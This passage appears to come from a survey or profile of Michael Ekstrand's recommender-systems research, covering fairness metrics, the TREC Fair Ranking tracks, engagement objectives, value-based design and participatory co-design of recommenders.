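Much of the disagreement comes from the target, meaning the share of attention each group should receive. Suppose men wrote eight of ten equally relevant books and women wrote two. A list that gives women 20% of the attention is perfectly fair if attention should follow relevance, but badly unfair if each group should receive half. The two targets agree only when the groups have produced equal amounts of relevant work.

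Changing one setting in the browsing model can reverse which group a researcher reports a bias against. In a list with a man's book first and two women's books second and third, the man gets 1 unit of attention and the women get 0.75 between them if readers continue to each next book with probability 0.5. If the probability is 0.8, the man still gets 1, but the women get 1.44.

Some metrics divide one group's exposure by another's. They are undefined when the second group receives none, which is the most important case for a fairness test to catch. Metrics that subtract one from the other avoid this problem.

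Most of this work also assumes that people read down a single column, but streaming services and online shops often display items in a grid. Suppose readers give equal attention to everything in a row and half as much to the next row. Four items, two by women followed by two by men, get equal attention on a screen four items wide. On a phone two items wide, the women's items get twice as much attention as the men's. The fairness of the same ranking therefore depends on the device. In *Towards Optimizing Ranking in Grid-Layout for Provider-side Fairness* (2024), Raj and Ekstrand adapted re-ranking methods to grids and studied the influence of screen size. Any such result depends on knowing how people look at a grid.

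More recent criticism concerns the mathematics of the metrics. In the University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) argues that researchers have often proposed and used measures without checking how they behave. It may be unclear which recommendations would get the best or worst score, and some measures fail because they divide by zero. Others have theoretical limits that no real set of recommendations can reach. For example, a service with 500 places in its lists and 1,000 items cannot show every item equally often, so even its fairest possible lists will fall short of a perfect score. Rampisela corrects some of these flaws and identifies others as unresolvable. Researchers therefore need to compare a fairness score with the best and worst scores possible on the same data.

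### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

Ekstrand helped organise a shared test of fair ranking at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In each of the four years below, the organisers released data and a task, research teams submitted rankings, and the organisers scored them all the same way.

| Year | Task | Groups | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
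| 2019 | Reorder research papers | Authors in more and less developed economies; authors by citation record | Gap between share of exposure and share of relevance |
| 2020 | Reorder or search for research papers | Authors in more and less developed economies | Distance from target expected exposure |
| 2021 | Find Wikipedia articles for editors to improve | Subjects by continent and gender | Fairness × nDCG for one list; expected exposure for many |
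| 2022 | Find Wikipedia articles for editors to improve | Nine attributes | As in 2021 |

*Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes the track's first year, when teams reordered results from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar without knowing which groups the organisers would compare. A random shuffle scored well on fairness and worst on usefulness. The teams' fairness rankings changed when the organisers grouped authors by citation record instead of by country, so a system that was fair to one set of groups was not reliably fair to another.

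The data were a problem too. The organisers treated a paper as relevant if someone had clicked on it, but searchers may favour famous names, an advantage the track was meant to counteract. Teams also received only the few papers that the search engine had ranked near the top, so they could not move up a good paper that it had ranked low.

The 2020 track added a search of the whole collection. In *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021) report that each of 200 queries appeared 100 times, so teams could vary the order and the organisers could measure expected exposure. Six teams submitted 28 sets of rankings. The best reordering systems used more than one ordering per query, which is consistent with the theory, but they also used outside data, so the track could not isolate the benefit of randomness.

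In 2021 the track shifted its focus from authors to the subjects of articles. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a search tool for Wikipedia editors looking for articles to improve. If the tool favours articles about men or about Europe, editors will do more of their work on those articles.

The organisers had to decide what a fair share would be. Among the Wikipedia articles in their data with a recorded gender for the subject, about 19% were about women. Using that figure as the target would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's bias, and requiring equality would have ignored real differences between topics. They averaged the existing distribution with an ideal one, which was near equality for gender and followed world population for geography. For a topic with the same gender balance as Wikipedia as a whole, the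 target for women would be about 34%. The organisers called this a compromise, and no data could prove that it was correct.

In the first 2021 task, systems returned a single list. Its fairness measure, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), compares each group's share of attention with the target and gives 1 for a perfect match. The organisers multiplied AWRF by nDCG, so a system had to be both fair and relevant to score well. The winner had slightly lower nDCG than the fifth-placed system, 0.207 against 0.217, but much higher AWRF, 0.83 against 0.66. In the second task, systems returned 100 lists per query, and articles that needed more work also got priority. One team took the top four places in the first task and the bottom four in the second. The tasks differed in several ways, so the change of metric may not be the only reason for the reversal.

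A year later the organisers increased the number of attributes from two to nine. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) lists occupation, the age of the topic and the location of an article's sources among them. The first letter of the title also counted, because editors often work through articles alphabetically. The attributes formed more than 11 million combinations, far more than a list of 500 articles can represent. Among the nine highest-scoring systems for single lists, fairness ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52, while relevance, measured by nDCG, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Relevance therefore largely decided their order, even though the score was meant to reward both.

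### Gender stereotypes in children's products

A system can divide attention fairly among providers and still do harm through what it shows. If an online shop completes a search for a toy truck with "for boys" and a search for a doll with "for girls", it repeats a stereotype even if every manufacturer gets equal exposure.

For *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) compiled a list of children's products that earlier research had associated with gender stereotypes, then searched for such products on several shopping sites. They found gender stereotypes in both the search suggestions and the results. Their measurement methods were preliminary, and an audit of a shop's responses cannot show how those responses affect children or what parents buy. Suggestions deserve particular attention because they appear before the shopper has finished typing, and a parent who types "toy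 truck" may have had no gender in mind.

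## Who decides what a recommender should aim for

The company that runs a recommender decides what it should aim for, and most users have no say. Shoppers, for example, don't choose the suggestions that appear as they type. Ekstrand has studied what users choose when they get the chance, and he has argued that they and other affected people should share in the decision.

### Letting users choose an algorithm

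Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014), in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, asked 582 MovieLens users to compare film lists from two of three algorithms (user–user filtering, item–item filtering and matrix factorisation). The users judged how accurate, varied, unfamiliar and personal each list seemed and how satisfied they were with it, then picked the algorithm they would rather use in future.

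Users chose item–item filtering and matrix factorisation about equally often, and user–user filtering much less. They were more satisfied with varied lists and less satisfied with lists of unfamiliar films. The finding about unfamiliar films challenges researchers who count novelty as a benefit because they see little point in recommending a film someone already plans to watch. But these users were judging titles on a screen, and an unfamiliar film may look like a bad recommendation until someone watches it.

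Ekstrand and other GroupLens researchers then ran a field study during the launch of a new version of MovieLens. Each user started with a randomly assigned algorithm and could switch to another. About a quarter of the roughly 3,000 users switched, mostly trying a few algorithms and settling on one. Matrix factorisation was the most popular choice, and item–item filtering was a close second. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not predict which algorithm a person would choose, so the researchers could not have used them to pick one for each user.

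A quarter is probably more than most services could expect, since MovieLens attracts people who enjoy rating films. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a survey Ekstrand wrote with 21 co-authors, reports that no more than a few percent of users ever use most recommender controls. People can also misjudge the controls they do use. In one experiment the survey cites, users were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another, users could adjust the variety of their feeds, but the variety they perceived was unrelated to the variety they got.

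### What clicks leave out

When people don't use controls, a service has to infer what they want from what they do. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016), Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen argued that designers should listen to what users say as well as watch their behaviour. They were thinking of people who want to change, for example by becoming fitter or living more sustainably. Such people's past choices don't reveal these goals, even if they predict what the people will do next.

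There are other reasons to doubt clicks. Stray and colleagues note that people may click because they are addicted, badly informed or under pressure, or because they have settled for less than they want. The same behaviour can also mean different things for different people. If older people read more slowly, a service that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how much they like its articles. And some of what matters, such as a person's well-being, may not show up in the service's data.

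The main argument for behavioural data is its volume, which is many orders of magnitude greater than surveys can provide. A service can question only a small fraction of its users, and POPROX got few replies to its weekly survey even from people who had agreed to take part in research. Survey answers also have their own biases, since they change with the wording of the question and people tend to give answers that make them look good.

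Some companies combine the two by surveying a sample of users, training a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and applying its predictions to everyone else. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with past recommendations. This method makes up for the shortage of answers but doesn't remove the biases in them, and the company has to keep checking the predictions against real answers. Stray and colleagues found that the method was common in industry but that there was almost no public research on it.

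### How a recommender gets the wrong objective

Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, during normal use of a service, that is thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Clicks, shares and viewing time are typical examples. They use a simplified news service to show how a system that maximises engagement can go wrong.

1. The company wants to show articles that readers find worthwhile, but it can't observe this directly.
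2. It chooses clicks and shares as substitutes, and scores each article as the probability of a click plus five times the probability of a share.
3. It trains a model on past behaviour to predict both probabilities.
4. It shows the highest-scoring articles first.

Suppose two articles are competing for the top place.

| Article | Chance of a click | Chance of a share | Engagement score | Chance the reader finds it worthwhile |
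|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry headline | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Careful explainer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The recommender ranks the angry headline first even though the model predicted every click and share correctly. More data or a better model would not help, because the mistake is in step 2. AI researchers call this a badly specified objective, and it makes recommenders an alignment problem. Stray and colleagues describe alignment as the effort to make AI systems carry out the intentions of their designers and users, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance.

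The gap can widen over time. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people know that decisions depend on it. Publishers who see that angry headlines succeed will write more of them.

The recommender may also change its users' tastes. If people click on one kind of article, the system shows them more of it, which may strengthen their preference for it. Several simulations have produced this effect, but the evidence from real services is mixed. In an experiment on Twitter, people saw less politically extreme material in the algorithmic feed than in a chronological one. An engagement objective can fail in the way the example shows, but it is much less certain that such objectives have polarised whole populations.

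The company could add a third term to the score, a weight multiplied by the predicted chance that a reader would call the article worthwhile. The explainer then ranks above the angry headline if the weight is above 0.4. Someone still has to choose the weight. Researchers have tried to infer such weights for Twitter by treating a rare action, clicking "see less often", as a reliable sign that a post had negative value, and using it to estimate the value of likes and shares. With this method, someone has to choose which action to treat as reliable.

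### A list of values, but no ranking

People who reject engagement as a recommender's goal still have to decide what should replace it. In the preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out that a news service that avoids false stories still has to choose among the true ones. They therefore organised their work around values, meaning "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and not only harms.

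The researchers began with a list of values drawn from four existing sources: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC study of its users, a set of well-being measures and a process for ethical design. About 40 people discussed the list at a workshop run through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were based in the United States, so the researchers added ideas from the feminist ethics of care and from African philosophical traditions that emphasise relationships. They then merged and edited the results into 32 values, including privacy, mental health, entertainment, fairness, civic engagement and duty.

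Stray and colleagues treat alignment, fairness, well-being and "integrity" (the industry's term for finding and moderating content that breaks a platform's rules) as overlapping ways to discuss values. On this view, a recommender that serves women worse than men and one that promotes angry headlines have a similar fault, since each has an objective that omits something people care about. They state in the preprint that they offer no general theory of how to align recommenders.

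The list also does not settle conflicts between its entries. Suppose a service can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and the user asks for dieting videos. Control and autonomy are reasons to show the videos, while mental and physical health are reasons to withhold them. Stray and colleagues raise this case as an open ethical question.

Their longest worked example concerns a news service that wants readers to understand several political perspectives. The team first checks whether showing people opposing views might backfire. To build a metric, it has human raters judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from different sides, then trains a model to predict their judgments. Next it chooses a design, such as changing the ranking or adding links to other viewpoints below each story, and tests it on stored data and then on a small group of users. If diversity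 rises but engagement falls, staff negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. After release, the company sets limits, called "guardrails", on how far later changes may reduce diversity, and keeps checking whether readers have become more tolerant.

The exercise assumes that readers see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant, but the evidence for both assumptions is mixed. The process also begins after someone has decided that diversity should have priority, and the company negotiates the trade-offs internally. Eight of the 22 authors worked for Meta, Google, Spotify or Adobe. This gave the paper unusual access to information about how large services operate, little of which is public, and it may also explain why the company's authority goes unquestioned in the example.

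Besides changing the ranking, a service can collect feedback through buttons that people already have a reason to press, since few people use settings pages. LinkedIn's "Insightful" reaction, for example, sends a message to the person who posted and also records why the reader valued the post. A service can also use reinforcement learning to train a system on the results of a whole sequence of recommendations instead of the next click. In one educational service, reinforcement learning led to faster learning and more completed courses than a fixed sequence did. But a system trained this way could also learn to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

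Some apparent trade-offs between people are avoidable. Readers don't compete with each other for good recommendations the way authors compete for the limited places in a list, so making recommendations worse for well-served readers would narrow the gap between them and other readers without helping anyone. Stray and colleagues, citing Ekstrand's monograph with Das, Burke and Diaz, suggest alternatives such as changing which features engineers work on first.

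Governments can also set goals, but legal terms are hard to turn into software. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders, which may have hundreds of interacting parts that engineers adjust continually. Several proposed laws refer to "amplification", which one definition measures as a type of content's share of people's feeds divided by its share of all posts. If a type makes up 1% of posts and 2% of feeds, its amplification is 2. If people then post so much more of it that it makes up 4% of posts and 3% of feeds, its amplification falls to 0.75, even though users see more of it.

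Stray and colleagues list eight open problems. The first is that there is no widely agreed process for involving the people a recommender affects in decisions about its priorities. Others include long-term outcomes, the need for better measurements and the difficulty of establishing what recommenders cause.

### Sharing the decision

Two years later, Ekstrand and five co-authors proposed an answer in *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi et al., 2025). They observe that users usually take part by evaluating designs someone else has made, often just by clicking or not clicking during a trial. They want users, creators and others to become co-designers. They draw on participatory design, which began in the Scandinavian workplace democracy movement as a way to give workers influence over the technology they used. The paper distinguishes four levels of participation.

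| Level | Role of participants |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions or preferences informally |
| Involvement | Contribute more substantially to decisions |
| Participation | Guide the design process and may set its agenda |
| Co-production | Have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes |

Co-design would change each stage of the work. The group starts by defining the problem, without assuming a recommender is the solution, and the first participants suggest who else should join. For a music service, listeners might want to hear about new releases, while artists might want the system to stop favouring their old hits. During design, the group decides which items qualify, what data the system may use and whether people can opt out. The group also helps choose the metrics and judges whether the results justify a release. Once the system is running, users regularly review its effects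 and can propose removing parts of it.

One of the paper's cases is a tool to help schoolteachers find factual texts written for a real audience, such as newspaper articles. Teachers told Ekstrand and colleagues in earlier interviews that they often couldn't find what they needed on Google and that search engines led them to paywalled articles. They wanted free texts that suited their students' interests, reading level and curriculum. Such interviews are a form of consultation. Under full co-design, teachers would also help decide what the model optimises and how to test it, because they know what works in their classrooms.

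The users of a global platform can't all meet in a room, as a small group of teachers can. Ekstrand and colleagues accept this and propose starting with small systems that have a well-defined purpose. They expect global designs to emerge by combining many local ones. Stray and colleagues describe one encouraging precedent for the small systems, in which representatives of the different parties helped to define the ranking for a recommender that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. It is less clear how local designs would combine when communities want incompatible things.

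Technical difficulty is another obstacle. Evaluation results can confuse even experienced designers, and some problems don't show up in a single list. A participant can see that a list is dull, but would need a metric such as expected exposure to tell whether a system treats authors fairly. Ekstrand and colleagues call for metrics and reports that non-experts can use, auditing tools, and software that lets communities adjust a recommender with little or no programming. Most of this research has yet to be done.

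Critics have complained that some participatory AI projects consist only of a single workshop where people comment on a finished design, a practice known as "participation-washing". Ekstrand and colleagues agree and propose sharing authority with participants throughout the project. At the level of co-production, participants have as much say as the designers over whether a system is fit to release.

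This is a demanding standard, and the paper doesn't explain why a profitable company would accept it. The paper acknowledges the conflict between revenue and power-sharing but doesn't claim to resolve it. It also offers the hypothesis that people would trust recommenders more if their communities had helped create them. The proposal is most plausible for schools, public broadcasters and artists' collectives, which may have less to lose by sharing control.

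### Contested terms in AI research

Ekstrand has also taken part in broader debates about responsible AI. In 2019 he helped organise FACTS-IR, a workshop on fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and safety in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. "Safety" has several meanings in AI, and in *Building Human Values* it includes protecting people from bullying, attacks and disturbing content.

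*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) is partly about such differences in meaning. Ekstrand wrote it with nine other researchers, including Alexandra Olteanu, another organiser of the workshop. They argue that AI researchers tend to equate rigour with the correct use of mathematical and computational methods. A study can meet that standard and still be worthless, for example if it trains a model to detect criminality from photographs of faces, on the false assumption that faces reveal character. The researchers therefore extend rigour to the background knowledge behind a study, the norms that shape it, how its concepts are defined, how its results are reported and what conclusions are drawn from them.

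The paper lists "value alignment", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "hallucination" and "human-likeness" as contested constructs, terms with competing or even conflicting definitions. When researchers use these terms without saying which definition they mean, it is hard to judge whether the field is making progress. This criticism is compatible with alignment research, and *Building Human Values* itself uses the term "value alignment" but defines both alignment and values. In the news example above, "aligned" could mean that the system maximises what readers click, what they say is worthwhile or what a panel of citizens has agreed on, and each definition could produce a different front page.

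In a footnote about their own motives, Olteanu and colleagues express concern about "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings". They don't identify this research, and they take no position in the footnote on how likely any particular danger from AI is.

The paper also questions replacing human study participants with AI-generated personas. Researchers value personas because they are cheap and available in large numbers, but Olteanu and colleagues warn that using them can conflict with the reasons for involving people, such as representation and inclusion. They add that better models alone would not remove the conflict. *Recommending With, Not For* raises the same objection. A simulated teacher might produce plausible opinions about a reading list, but the real teachers would still have no say in the tool they have to use.
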